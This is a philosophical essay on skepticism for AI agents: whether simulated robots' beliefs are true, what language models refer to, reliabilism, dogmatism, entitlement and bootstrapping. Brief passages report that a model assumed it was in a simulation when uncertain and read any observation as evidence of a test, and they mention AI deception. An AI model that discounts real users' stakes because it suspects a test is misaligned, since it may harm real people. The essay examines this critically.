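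In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers supported this view with the premise that physical theories describe structure. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, he restates one version of that premise as "Photons are whatever play the photon role". On a similar account, a door is something that blocks the robot's way when closed, lets the robot through when open, and stays in place when the camera turns away. A data structure in the simulator can do all of that within the simulated corridor.

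Terry Horgan objects that we are directly acquainted with space, and that nothing inside the computer has the spatial properties we attribute to things. Chalmers compares space with colour. Apples seem to have a simple, primitive redness that science has not found in them, but we are still right to call them red. Relativity has already undermined our intuitive picture of space in a similar way.

Christopher Peacocke imagines a world with two dimensions of space in which sounds interact only with other sounds of similar pitch. Pitch then plays part of the role of a third dimension, yet it seems wrong to call it space. Chalmers answers that if we discovered that pitch had been causing our experiences of a third dimension, we would say we had learned what that dimension is. He concedes that this is less clear if pitch plays no part in spatial experience. I find Horgan's objection weaker for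 a robot than for a person, because the robot's program may represent distance only as a number and have no experience of space that could be false in a simulation.

If Chalmers is right, the robot can have a higher credence that it faces an open door. Suppose it gives 0.60 to being in a live corridor, 0.30 to being in a simulation where it has always lived, and 0.10 to being in a simulation it entered last night. If simulated doors aren't doors, its credence that it faces an open door can be at most 0.60. If "I face an open door" is also true in a lifelong simulation, the limit is 0.90.

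Chalmers thinks this also rescues inference to the best explanation. On his view, any simulation that explains our experience as simply as a real world does also contains tables. A simulation that leaves us badly mistaken is a less simple explanation because it needs two mechanisms, such as one for the past and another for the present. But simplicity is a poor guide for a robot that knows engineers may switch its feed for practical reasons, such as a corridor being closed for cleaning.

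How much the robot gets right depends on what its simulator contains. If the simulator stores each door's position and hinge angle but no molecules, Chalmers would say that the doors exist but the robot's beliefs about their chemistry are false. If the simulator creates rooms only when the robot arrives, the robot is wrong about the rooms it hasn't visited. Chalmers thinks an agent would be completely wrong only if its experiences had no cause and looked orderly by coincidence.

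The question is harder to answer for tests in which one language model simulates another's tool results. Suppose the first model reports that a folder contains 400 emails but generates only the three that the tested model opens. The tested model's beliefs about those three emails refer to something, but its beliefs about the other 397 don't, because those emails were never generated.

### Real but misleading

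In *Illusory world skepticism*, Schneider accepts that simulated worlds are real and that bits are as good a foundation for reality as particles, but she argues that the inhabitants of these worlds could still be deceived. In her example, a superintelligent AI called Pandora builds a world with different laws from Pandora's own world, gives it a fake history and an invented religion, and fills it with AIs that spread disinformation. Schneider calls such a world illusory because its maker sets out to distort and deceive on a large scale. A climate model isn't illusory in this sense, because its makers aim for accuracy even where they have to simplify.

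She suggests that the likelihood that we live in an illusory world may be below ten percent. She takes the possibility seriously because the civilisations most able to simulate a world may be run by superintelligent AIs, and present AI systems already sometimes deceive people. That reasoning depends on the simulation argument and on guesses about civilisations nobody has observed. Her main point depends on neither, because the inhabitants of a real world can still be wrong about it.

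Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that such cases support only local skepticism, doubt about some beliefs rather than nearly all of them. Pandora's example supports this. Her world's laws differ from those outside, but scientists inside who discover them have discovered how their own world works. Their beliefs about the fake history are false, as are the beliefs they hold because of the disinformation. They are also wrong if they think their universe is all there is. People in an unsimulated world can make all of these mistakes, and a liar can cause most of them.

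Schneider's emphasis on motive also seems misplaced to me. An engineer who doesn't want to deceive the robot may still create a corridor one morning and give the robot a ten-year maintenance log for it because the software requires one. The robot's beliefs about those ten years would be as false as if Pandora had written the log.

A local mistake can still matter more than everything the agent gets right. Chalmers says that "friend" and "action" don't change their meaning inside a simulation the way "hair" does. The same seems true of "person". If the email assistant believes that deleting a folder will harm a person, and the user is only a script, there is no simulated person to make the belief true. Claude Mythos 5 needed to know whether a software developer was someone it could hurt, which doesn't depend on whether simulated tables are real.

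The philosopher Grace Helton takes this worry further. She suggests that many simulations may contain only one mind, because they would take fewer resources to run or because their makers would rather not create beings who suffer. Chalmers replies that one simulation with a billion conscious inhabitants contains a thousand times as many minds as a million simulations with one each, so even if most simulations contain only one mind, few conscious beings need be alone. This reply is less reassuring for an AI assistant, because developers commonly test one assistant at a time against invented users and have no simulation of a billion assistants to outweigh those tests.

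### Three robots

The first case is a robot that engineers have trained and run only in a simulator. On Chalmers's view, its belief that the door is open is true. Schneider could agree if the engineers made the corridor as accurate as their resources allowed. If they loaded a false history, both would say that the robot is wrong about the past. A robot that has learned only to predict frames and pass through doors also has few beliefs about anything further away, so it has less to get wrong than a person in the same simulation.

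Engineers often train a robot in simulation and then put it to work in a real building. If the robot's internal state for "door" refers only to the data structures that shaped it, then its belief that it faces an open door is false in the real building, even though it drives through the doorway successfully. Most people would say that the robot was right, which suggests that the history of its inputs doesn't alone determine what the state refers to. The engineers kept adjusting that state until it picked out openings the robot could pass through, so perhaps it refers to whatever its function is to pick out, simulated or real.

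A robot that learned in real corridors and entered a simulator last night is in a worse position. Chalmers imagines a man who flies to Las Vegas in a simulation that began yesterday, while he is really lying in a laboratory in Tucson. His idea of Las Vegas comes from the outside world, so his belief that he is there is false, although he still knows that there is water in the oceans. Likewise, the robot is wrong that there is a door in front of it, but its general beliefs about doors are still true. The disagreement between Chalmers and Schneider doesn't extend to this case. Putnam's argument can't help the robot either, because the robot learned its words among real things and so can wonder, in the ordinary sense, whether it is in a simulator.

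Baumann (2019) points out in *Brains In Vats?* that a subject wired to a computer could still know a good deal about its surroundings if the operator took care to give it true beliefs. Suppose that sensors in a real corridor continually update the simulated one. Then the robot sees an open door because a real door is open. Its belief is true, and the simulation connects it to the real door as well as a camera cable would.

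A person who stayed in the simulated Las Vegas for forty years might gradually come to use "Las Vegas" to mean the simulated city. Chalmers holds that what someone's words refer to depends on the world where they have spent most of their life, so it is vague when the change happens. A robot whose parameters stay fixed after training may never undergo this change, because everything it learned about doors came from real ones.

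The remaining robot spends alternate days in a real corridor and a simulated one, and learns from both. Chalmers sets aside people who travel back and forth, so his paper doesn't cover this case. The natural interpretation is that the robot's word "door" covers both kinds, just as a child who plays video games uses the word for doors on the screen and at home. "The door is open" can then be true on either day, but "This door could trap someone's fingers" is true only on real days, if nobody in the simulator has fingers that can hurt.

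This robot has the widest range of true beliefs and the most reason to ask which corridor it is in. It has dealt with both kinds of door, so it can learn what each allows it to do and have a separate word for each. If it can't tell the days apart, its credence that today's corridor is real should be about one half, however confident it is that the door is open.

### What do a language model's words refer to?

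A language model that learned only from text has had no sensory contact with the things the text describes. Stevan Harnad described the difficulty this raises in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), before such models existed. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese dictionary would find that every definition led to more symbols, never to a horse or a door. Harnad concluded that some symbols must get their meaning from an ability to sort and recognise things through the senses, and that other symbols can then build on those. In *Language Writ Large* (2025), he still describes the grounding that models get from text as parasitic on people's sensory grounding.

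In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière updated the question for modern models, which compute with vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of symbols. They distinguish several meanings of grounding and argue that the relevant one is reference, a connection between an internal state and something in the world. In their view, a state refers to a thing if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of doing so through a history of selection. Training a model on human judgments of whether its answers are true selects states for tracking the world as well as for predicting words. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that predicting text alone may be enough in some limited areas, and that cameras or a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

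Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). Someone who knows almost nothing about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him by name, because she got the name through other speakers who could. Similarly, a model's training text, unlike an ant's track in the sand, has a history that leads back to people who dealt with the things they wrote about. One can reply that a parrot also gets its words from people, so this history can't be enough without some ability to use the words as speakers do.

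Chalmers argued in a 2023 lecture, *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, that a being with no senses could still think, for example about mathematics or its own existence. If he is right, a language model's lack of senses doesn't prove that it has no thoughts, though this doesn't show that it has any. A thinker that could reason only about numbers would also have no beliefs about external objects, such as doors, to justify.

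If a model's words refer to real things through its training text, the model resembles the robot that learned in real corridors. Its word "company" refers to companies even when a tester has placed it in an invented network, so its belief that it has entered a company's network is false. Adding detail to the invented network wouldn't make the belief true. The model can also use "simulation" in the ordinary sense, so it can properly ask whether it is in one.

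All this assumes that people wrote the text and had dealt with real doors, but an agent that doubts its whole history can't take either for granted.

### Asking only what comes next

In *Algorithmic idealism*, the physicist Müller (2025) proposes replacing the question of which world an agent is in with the question of what the agent should expect to experience next. The first of his two postulates is that an agent at a given moment is nothing more than its "self state", an abstract pattern, such as a string of bits, that records what it has observed. The second is that the chance of each possible next state is the one a universal method of induction would assign, given the present state.

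In Müller's simplest model, each new state adds one bit, and Solomonoff's method gives the probability of that bit. Müller counts only results that don't depend on the choice of universal machine as predictions. He intends the second postulate as a law of nature rather than as advice. Solomonoff's robot uses the prior to guess what its world will do, but in Müller's theory no underlying world determines what comes next. He proves that an agent's inputs may still settle into the pattern that some simple, lawful world would produce, with a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ for a world that takes K bits to describe. The agent can then treat that world as its surroundings for all practical purposes.

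On this theory, the same self state occurs in the real corridor and in every perfect copy, and the agent isn't located in any particular one. So asking whether it is in basic reality or in an accurate, isolated simulation is a category mistake. The question is meaningful only if something from outside gets into the simulation. The number of simulated agents doesn't matter either, so Müller rejects the step from "most agents like me are simulated" to "I am probably simulated". The agent should expect an ordinary corridor if induction predicts one.

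The theory is still a proposal. The simplest model can't represent forgetting, and Müller has yet to show that a better one would predict the distinctive results of quantum physics, which he regards as an important test.

It also has a strange consequence for anyone watching from outside. Suppose Charlie lives in a simulation, and its owner suddenly puts a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit beside her house. The figure on the owner's screen is astonished. But Charlie's own next experience depends only on her self state, which contained no hint of a rabbit, so she will probably go on living in a world without one. Müller calls the astonished figure a *probabilistic changeling*. It may well be conscious and remember Charlie's life, but Charlie probably won't become it.

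Now suppose engineers copy the robot a hundred times and show the rabbit to 99 of the copies. The theory still gives the original a high probability of seeing an ordinary corridor next, but the engineers observe that 99 out of 100 robots see a rabbit. If a robot has to decide in advance whether its copies should carry equipment for dealing with rabbits, it should use the engineers' figure of 99%.

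An agent that cares only about its own future inputs might accept all this, because it needs no other facts, but most useful agents have to care about more. Suppose a user asks the email assistant to pay for a patient's medicine. In one world, the money reaches a hospital, the patient recovers, and the assistant receives a receipt and a letter of thanks. In another, a program produces the same receipt and letter, and there is no patient. If the assistant's inputs will always be the same in both worlds, a theory of what it should expect next gives it no way to prefer the first.

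Müller doesn't recommend caring only about one's own inputs. On his account, for two agents to share a world, what happens to one from her own point of view has to match what the other sees happen to her. Whether they match depends on facts about her as well as on the observer's inputs. Chalmers makes a similar point in his reply to Helton: if other people had no minds, their lack of minds would be the bad thing, and our failure to know about it would matter much less. An assistant that wants the patient to recover therefore needs a belief about the patient, even if it can perfectly predict what will arrive in its inbox.

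## Can an agent be justified without ruling out deception first?

Huemer answers the skeptic by arguing that deception is improbable, so he accepts that the robot needs a reason to reject it. Other philosophers think this concedes too much, because the robot can be justified in believing that it faces an open door even if it has no argument against the hypothesis that someone is fabricating its frames.

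### Reliable processes

The best-known theory of this kind is *process reliabilism*, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Goldman noticed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true ones. He proposed that a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs, even if it sometimes produces false ones.

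Reasoning needs a separate rule, because even good reasoning produces falsehoods from false premises. Goldman required it only to be *conditionally* reliable, meaning its conclusions are mostly true when its premises are true. Suppose the robot's vision software turns pixels into the belief that the door is open, and its planner infers that the robot can reach the lift. The belief about the lift is justified if the planner is conditionally reliable and its premises, including the belief about the door, are justified.

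On this theory, the robot doesn't need to know that its vision is reliable. If the software is right 99 percent of the time, the robot's beliefs about doors are justified even if it has never considered whether its feed is live. Marchal and colleagues note that their approach to AI systems fits this view, since a system that reliably tracks the truth could produce justified outputs without understanding what truth is.

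Laurence BonJour objected that reliability isn't enough for justification. He imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence of his power. Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York, and the belief seems unjustified even though its source is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes a reply by Jack Lyons, who requires that a justified basic belief come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints. A vision network that learned from millions of labelled images of doors might qualify, but a module that someone secretly installed last night would not.

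### Two robots with the same program

Suppose two robots have the same program, history and camera frames, but one is in a real corridor while software shows the other one doors that don't exist. Internalists consider the two robots equally justified, but it seems reliabilists must disagree.

Stewart Cohen and others raised this *new evil demon problem* for reliabilism in the early 1980s. The deceived robot seems no less justified than the other, even though its way of forming beliefs is wholly unreliable in its surroundings, so reliability can't be necessary for justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* adds that anyone who calls the deceived thinker irrational should be able to point to the step where its reasoning went wrong. An engineer could compare the two programs' logs line by line and find no difference.

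Some reliabilists reply that the deceived robot is unjustified but has an excuse, just as a driver who exceeds the speed limit because a prankster changed the sign breaks the law but shouldn't be blamed. Kent Bach and Mylan Engel distinguish instead between the believer and the belief: the deceived thinker is justified in believing what it does, but its belief is not justified. Critics answer that these two claims contradict each other, because if a thinker is justified in believing something, its belief is justified. With machines, though, both assessments are useful. An engineer looking for bugs wants to know whether the program handles its inputs well, and the two robots do this equally well. Someone who wants to walk through the door cares whether the robot's report is reliable, and only one robot's is. The robot itself has no access to this difference, so it can't use it to decide what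 to believe.

Other replies change where a process has to be reliable. Goldman suggested counting only how well it works in a "non-manipulated environment", where nobody arranges things to match or conflict with the beliefs it produces. Vision works well in such environments, so the deceived robot would be justified too. But people arrange the surroundings of many robots to make the robots' beliefs true, for example by putting barcodes on warehouse shelves. A robot that can find boxes only by reading barcodes would not be justified by this standard, although its method works.

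Brad Majors and Sarah Sawyer instead judge a thinker's methods by their reliability in her "home world", the environments that gave her thoughts their content. This has an odd consequence for someone whom a demon starts to deceive after thirty years of normal life. Her new beliefs count as justified because her methods worked in her home world, but she would be wrong to infer that those methods are reliable where she is now. The theory may also set too low a standard for some AI systems. Anthropic suspected that training in simulations had inclined Claude Mythos 5 to assume it was in a simulation whenever it was unsure. If those simulations were its home world, the assumption was reliable there, and the theory would tend to count it as justified even on the real internet.

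Another question is which process to assess, known as the *generality problem*. Suppose that on 90 percent of days a robot has a live feed and is right about doors 99 percent of the time. On the other days it has a fabricated feed and is right 2 percent of the time. "Vision" is about 89 percent reliable overall, "vision with a live feed" 99 percent, and "vision with a fabricated feed" 2 percent. Goldman counted only what happens inside the thinker as part of the process. This helps an engineer identify a machine's process, because she can check exactly which algorithm ran. But the algorithm ran the same way on both kinds of day, so identifying it doesn't tell her which days to include when she calculates its reliability.

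### Taking experience at face value

James Pryor's theory treats the two robots alike. Pryor (2000) argues in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist* that when it perceptually seems to someone that something is so, she has some justification for believing it, and this justification doesn't rest on her justification for anything else. She needs no belief about how reliable her senses are, or even about what experience she is having. He calls this view *dogmatism*, although the justification is easy to lose. If she is looking at a vase that seems red and learns that a red lamp is shining on it, her experience no longer justifies her in believing that the vase is red.

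Pryor thinks the ambitious project of refuting skeptics from premises they accept is fairly hopeless. He takes on the modest project of identifying a mistake in their argument in a way that satisfies the rest of us. Skeptics assume that we must know we aren't deceived before perception can teach us anything, and Pryor denies this.

Pryor uses "experience" to mean a state that represents the world as being a certain way. The output of a robot's vision software might count if consciousness isn't required. However, many robots have evidence that takes away the justification an experience would otherwise give. A robot that knows its makers test most new machines in simulation has reason to doubt what it seems to see, just as someone who has heard that red lighting is common in a shop has reason to doubt that an item that looks red is red.

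### White's objection

In *Problems for Dogmatism*, Roger White (2006) argues that an appearance justifies a belief only if one has independent justification for rejecting the hypotheses on which that appearance would be misleading. One of his arguments uses probability.

Suppose that the robot gives 10 percent to the hypothesis that someone is showing it an open door where there is none. This predicts a frame with an open door for certain. If the feed is honest, the frame has a probability of only 50 percent, because the real door is open half the time. When the robot receives the frame, its credence in deception becomes

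0.10 × 1 / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.10 / 0.55,

or about 18 percent. Its credence in an open door rises from 45 to 82 percent, so the frame is good evidence for the door. But it is also evidence for the deception, which predicted exactly this frame.

The robot's final credence that the door is open, 82 percent, is lower than its initial 90 percent credence that it wasn't being deceived in this way. If the robot updates only on what its frame shows, the final credence can't exceed the initial one, whatever the numbers. A robot that started with only 10 percent credence that its feed was genuine would end with about 5 percent credence that the door is open after seeing the same frame. So the robot seems to need prior confidence that its inputs are genuine, and the frame can't supply it.

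Dogmatists have several replies. One accepts the calculation but denies that it shows what justifies the robot's belief in the door. Miller's *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist* traces this reply to an idea of Nicholas Silins. The robot may need a high initial credence in honest inputs without that credence justifying its belief, just as it needs a charged battery to see the door without the battery being part of its evidence. This reply may preserve dogmatism as stated, but the robot still needs a suitable prior, and the reply doesn't explain where that prior comes from.

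Miller's own reply is to reject the assumption that the robot learns only what its frame shows. If experience directly justifies beliefs about the world, the robot should also update on the door being open. It can do this with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule, which lets an experience raise a credence without making it certain. Suppose the frame raises the robot's credence that the door is open to 95 percent. The robot could see this frame without an open door only if it were being deceived, so its credence in deception falls from 10 percent to 5.

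Jeffrey's rule doesn't provide the figure of 95 percent, though. It calculates what else should change once something else has set that figure. The deceiver in this example always shows an open door, so a frame showing a closed door would lower the robot's credence in deception to zero. The robot therefore knows in advance that this credence will fall whatever it sees. Claude Mythos 5 made a similar mistake when it took both odd and normal observations as signs of a simulation. A dogmatist can answer that the rule against such predictable changes applies only to an agent that learns nothing beyond what its frames show, which is the assumption in dispute. But a designer would still have good reason to worry about a robot that trusts its camera more every time it looks.

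Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, question the logic behind the calculation. The proof that an appearance can't raise the probability of "if it appears so, it is so" relies on the classical principle that every claim is either true or false. Intuitionistic logic, which some mathematicians prefer, lacks that principle, and the result doesn't hold there. Jehle and Weatherson prove that an agent with even a small doubt about which logic is correct can coherently become more confident in such a conditional after the appearance. This shows that dogmatism can be coherent, but not that anyone should have the unusual credences it requires. Most robots calculate with ordinary probabilities, so the reply doesn't help them unless someone rewrites their software.

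### Moore's hands

In 1939 the philosopher G. E. Moore offered a proof of the external world. He held up his hands, said "Here is one hand, and here is another", and concluded that external objects exist. The conclusion follows, and Moore said he knew the premises although he couldn't prove them. The robot's version would be "Here is a door, so there is an external world."

Almost everyone finds Moore's proof of an external world unsatisfactory. Pryor thinks this is because the proof gives a doubter no new reason to accept its premises. On his view, Moore can still be justified in believing them, because Moore sees his hands.

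Crispin Wright thinks Moore's argument has a deeper fault, which is that Moore needs his conclusion before he can use his evidence for the premise. In *The Perils of Dogmatism* (2007), Wright gives the example of a light outside his bedroom window. Whether the light is evidence of a setting full moon or a parked car's headlight may depend on what he knows about the lunar cycle and which way the room faces. Likewise, Moore's experience supports the claim that he has hands only given the information that there is a material world and that his senses are a fairly good guide to it.

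Wright had set out the general pattern in his contribution to *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies, 2004). For the robot, it has three parts:

- The frame looks in every way as if the door is open.
- The door is open.
- There is a material world.

The frame supports the belief about the door only if the robot is already justified in accepting that there is a material world, but the only obvious way to learn this is from beliefs like the one about the door. Wright finds the same circle in beliefs about the past, other people's minds and the laws of nature. He calls a claim like the last one on the list a *cornerstone*, because without justification for it we couldn't rationally claim justification for any belief in the area.

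### Trust without evidence

Wright argues that the circle shows at most that nobody can acquire evidence for a cornerstone. People may still have a right to accept one if something other than evidence can give them that right. Wright proposes that something can, and he calls it *entitlement*. A person with an entitlement to accept something is beyond rational criticism for accepting it, even if they have done nothing to find out whether it is true.

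Entitlement is a right to *accept* a cornerstone, which may be less than a right to believe it. Wright is willing to grant that beliefs must be based on evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on skepticism. To accept a claim is to act and reason roughly as one would if one believed it. This creates a problem for an agent with credences. The robot can drive and plan as if its feed were live while being only 90 percent confident that it is, but then its credence that the door is open can't exceed 90 percent. To raise that limit, entitlement would have to permit a higher credence that the feed is live, not just acting and reasoning as if it were.

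Another worry is that entitlement may have nothing to do with truth. A patient might recover faster if she trusts her doctor, but that doesn't show the doctor is competent. Pedersen (2009), in *Entitlement, value and rationality*, considers the reply that trusting a cornerstone is a dominant strategy, one that is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better. Trusting the feed gives the robot many true beliefs if the feed is live, and if it is fabricated, the robot won't learn much about the corridor whether or not it trusts the feed. This reasoning resembles Reichenbach's defence of induction, and Wright (2014), in *On Epistemic Entitlement II*, looks for a prototype of entitlement in Reichenbach's ideas.

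But trust dominates only if false beliefs do no harm. If the feed is fabricated, a trusting robot acquires thousands of false beliefs, while one that suspends judgment acquires none. The harm can be greater when an agent acts on such beliefs. If the email assistant trusts a forged message from its user and sends her savings to a thief, it would have done better to trust less.

### Hinges

Ludwig Wittgenstein's last notes, published as *On Certainty* in 1969, are an important source for this approach. He compared some certainties to the hinges of a door, which must stay in place for the door to turn. Someone who checks a historical date has to take for granted that the earth existed last week, and can't check that in the same way.

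Duncan Pritchard argues that our hinge commitments aren't ordinary beliefs, because reasons neither produce nor remove them. He takes the closure principle to cover only beliefs that someone could reach by competent reasoning. So, on his view, a person's justification for believing that there is a door need not extend to her commitment that she isn't radically deceived. Even if this works for people, it won't work for a robot that assigns a probability to that commitment, because the laws of probability connect that probability to its credence that there is a door.

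Annalisa Coliva holds instead that the practice of learning about objects through the senses partly consists in assuming that such objects exist. In her view, nothing could justify this assumption, but making it is not irrational because it is part of being rational about such matters. Critics worry that people could defend a practice built on a different assumption in the same way. Coliva's defenders can reply that people have no working alternative, but engineers can build one. A robot that assumes all its frames come from a program could predict them just as well, and pass through doors just as often, as a robot that assumes they come from a real corridor.

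### What could entitle a program?

People don't choose their hinges, but someone can set a robot's by typing a number into a file, which makes it harder to treat a hinge as beyond question. Making the robot unable to doubt its feed would not help. Goldman pointed out that some people were so dazzled by the presidency that they couldn't doubt Richard Nixon's honesty even after the worst evidence of Watergate had emerged, and their inability to doubt him did not justify their trust.

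The robot has to assume something to learn anything, which is a reason to give it an assumption but not a reason to choose "live" over "generated". Subjective Bayesians face the same limit when they say that conclusions are justified relative to a prior.

Cohen has proposed that the entitlement comes from rational rules of inference. One such rule allows a person who seems to see something red to conclude, unless there is reason for doubt, that something red is there. She can also suppose that she seems to see something red and use the rule to infer, within that supposition, that something red is there. She can then drop the supposition and accept, without any particular experience, that if she seems to see something red, there is something red.

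A program could easily do this by running its vision software on an invented frame. But a robot with a bad rule, such as inferring a closed door from a frame of an open one, could do the same and derive "if I seem to see an open door, the door is closed". Cohen's method therefore works only with rational rules, and it can't identify which rules those are.

For a machine, the designers' reasons seem a better candidate, at least for an externalist. Perhaps an engineer set the robot to trust its camera because she had checked the cable. Her check is close to ordinary evidence, although she has that evidence and the robot doesn't. The robot's entitlement is also only as reliable as her check. If a colleague later tells the robot that half of all feeds are now generated, the robot has evidence about whether its feed is real and can no longer rely on a right to trust the camera without evidence.

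### A sensor that certifies itself

If the robot may trust its sensor without first checking it, it seems able to prove that the sensor works just by using it. Jonathan Vogel raised this problem in 2000 with the case of Roxanne, who believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows, though she has no prior reason to think it reliable. When the gauge reads "full", she believes both that it reads "full" and that the tank is full, and she infers that the gauge is right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, and hardly anyone accepts it as a good way to test a gauge.

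Suppose a robot thinks its door sensor is equally likely to be always right or right only half the time, at random. The door is open on half of all mornings. Each morning the robot reads the sensor, believes it, and records the reading as correct. A correct reading is twice as probable if the sensor is always right, so after ten mornings the odds that it is always right seem to have risen to 1,024 to 1. But the robot has observed only the readings, not whether they were correct. Either kind of sensor would show "open" half the time, so any list of ten readings is equally probable with either, and the odds should still be 1 to 1.

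The robot's mistake was to treat each belief it got from the sensor as a separate observation of the door. Jonathan Weisberg has proposed banning this kind of feedback. Other philosophers would ban any investigation that could never count against the hypothesis under test. Roxanne's gauge could not have failed her test, because she had no other source of information about the tank.

Cohen pointed out in 2002 that the problem affects not only reliabilism but every theory on which a source can justify beliefs before anyone has reason to think it reliable, including Pryor's. But James Van Cleve argues that giving up all such theories leads to widespread skepticism, because if no source can justify anything until we have justified our trust in it, we can never begin to justify our beliefs. It may be sensible to let the robot use its sensor but forbid it to count the sensor's agreement with itself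 as evidence.

The robot can still run some tests by itself. If its camera shows an open door and it drives forward without detecting a collision, the bumper reading has confirmed the camera image in a test that could have failed. This kind of test can reveal a broken camera, but not software that generates both signals.

### Checks from outside

Designers can do what Roxanne didn't and compare the sensor with something else. Suppose engineers fit a magnetic switch to the door frame and compare its readings with the robot's on 1,000 occasions, and the two agree on 970. If the switch was wrong on 10 of the 1,000 occasions, the robot was right on between 960 and 980. If the switch was wrong on 200, the robot was right on between 770 and 830. The same rate of agreement can therefore support very different conclusions about the robot, depending on how accurate the switch is.

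Wright makes a similar point about measuring his desk. A reading of 1.75 metres can't be better evidence than his independent grounds for thinking that the tape measure was properly calibrated and that he read it carefully. The engineers' comparison is likewise limited by their grounds for trusting the switch. They also need grounds for thinking that the switch's errors are independent of the robot's. If someone had filled in missing switch readings by copying the robot's answers, the comparison would partly be bootstrapping again.

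A calibration covers only the conditions in which the engineers carried it out. A sensor that is 97 percent reliable in daylight may be much less reliable at night, and one that was reliable last year may have drifted since. A past test with a connected camera also doesn't show that the camera is connected today, but the engineers can check that by following the cable.

The robot learns the result from a message, so its justification now depends partly on other people. Sanford Goldberg argues that this is true of testimony in general. Suppose someone tells a friend what she saw, but she looked slightly too hastily to be justified in believing it herself. Goldberg holds that the friend's belief is unjustified too, however sensibly he judged her report. By the same reasoning, if the engineers never tested the switch, a robot that relies on their certificate isn't justified, even if it has every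 reason to consider them careful. An internalist would say the robot is justified and the engineers are at fault.

The engineers' beliefs also need a source of justification. They can test the switch against a better instrument, but someone has to read that instrument, and nobody has calibrated human perception as a whole against something outside it. An engineer who trusts her eyes depends on their actual reliability, the force of experience itself, or an entitlement to trust them. A certificate can therefore make the robot's beliefs about as justified as its designers' beliefs, but it can't give the robot an answer to skepticism that they lack.

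Outside checks may become harder to get. Marchal and colleagues want trust in AI agents to rest on demonstrated competence, openness to being shown wrong and good intellectual conduct, with technical records of where information came from. They warn that human review of AI agents' work could become obsolete as those agents produce more knowledge. If other AI agents take over the reviewing, their agreement will be weaker evidence the more their errors share causes. If one copy of a vision program mistook a photograph of an open door for a real one, a hundred copies would make the same mistake, and their agreement would add nothing to the first copy's report.
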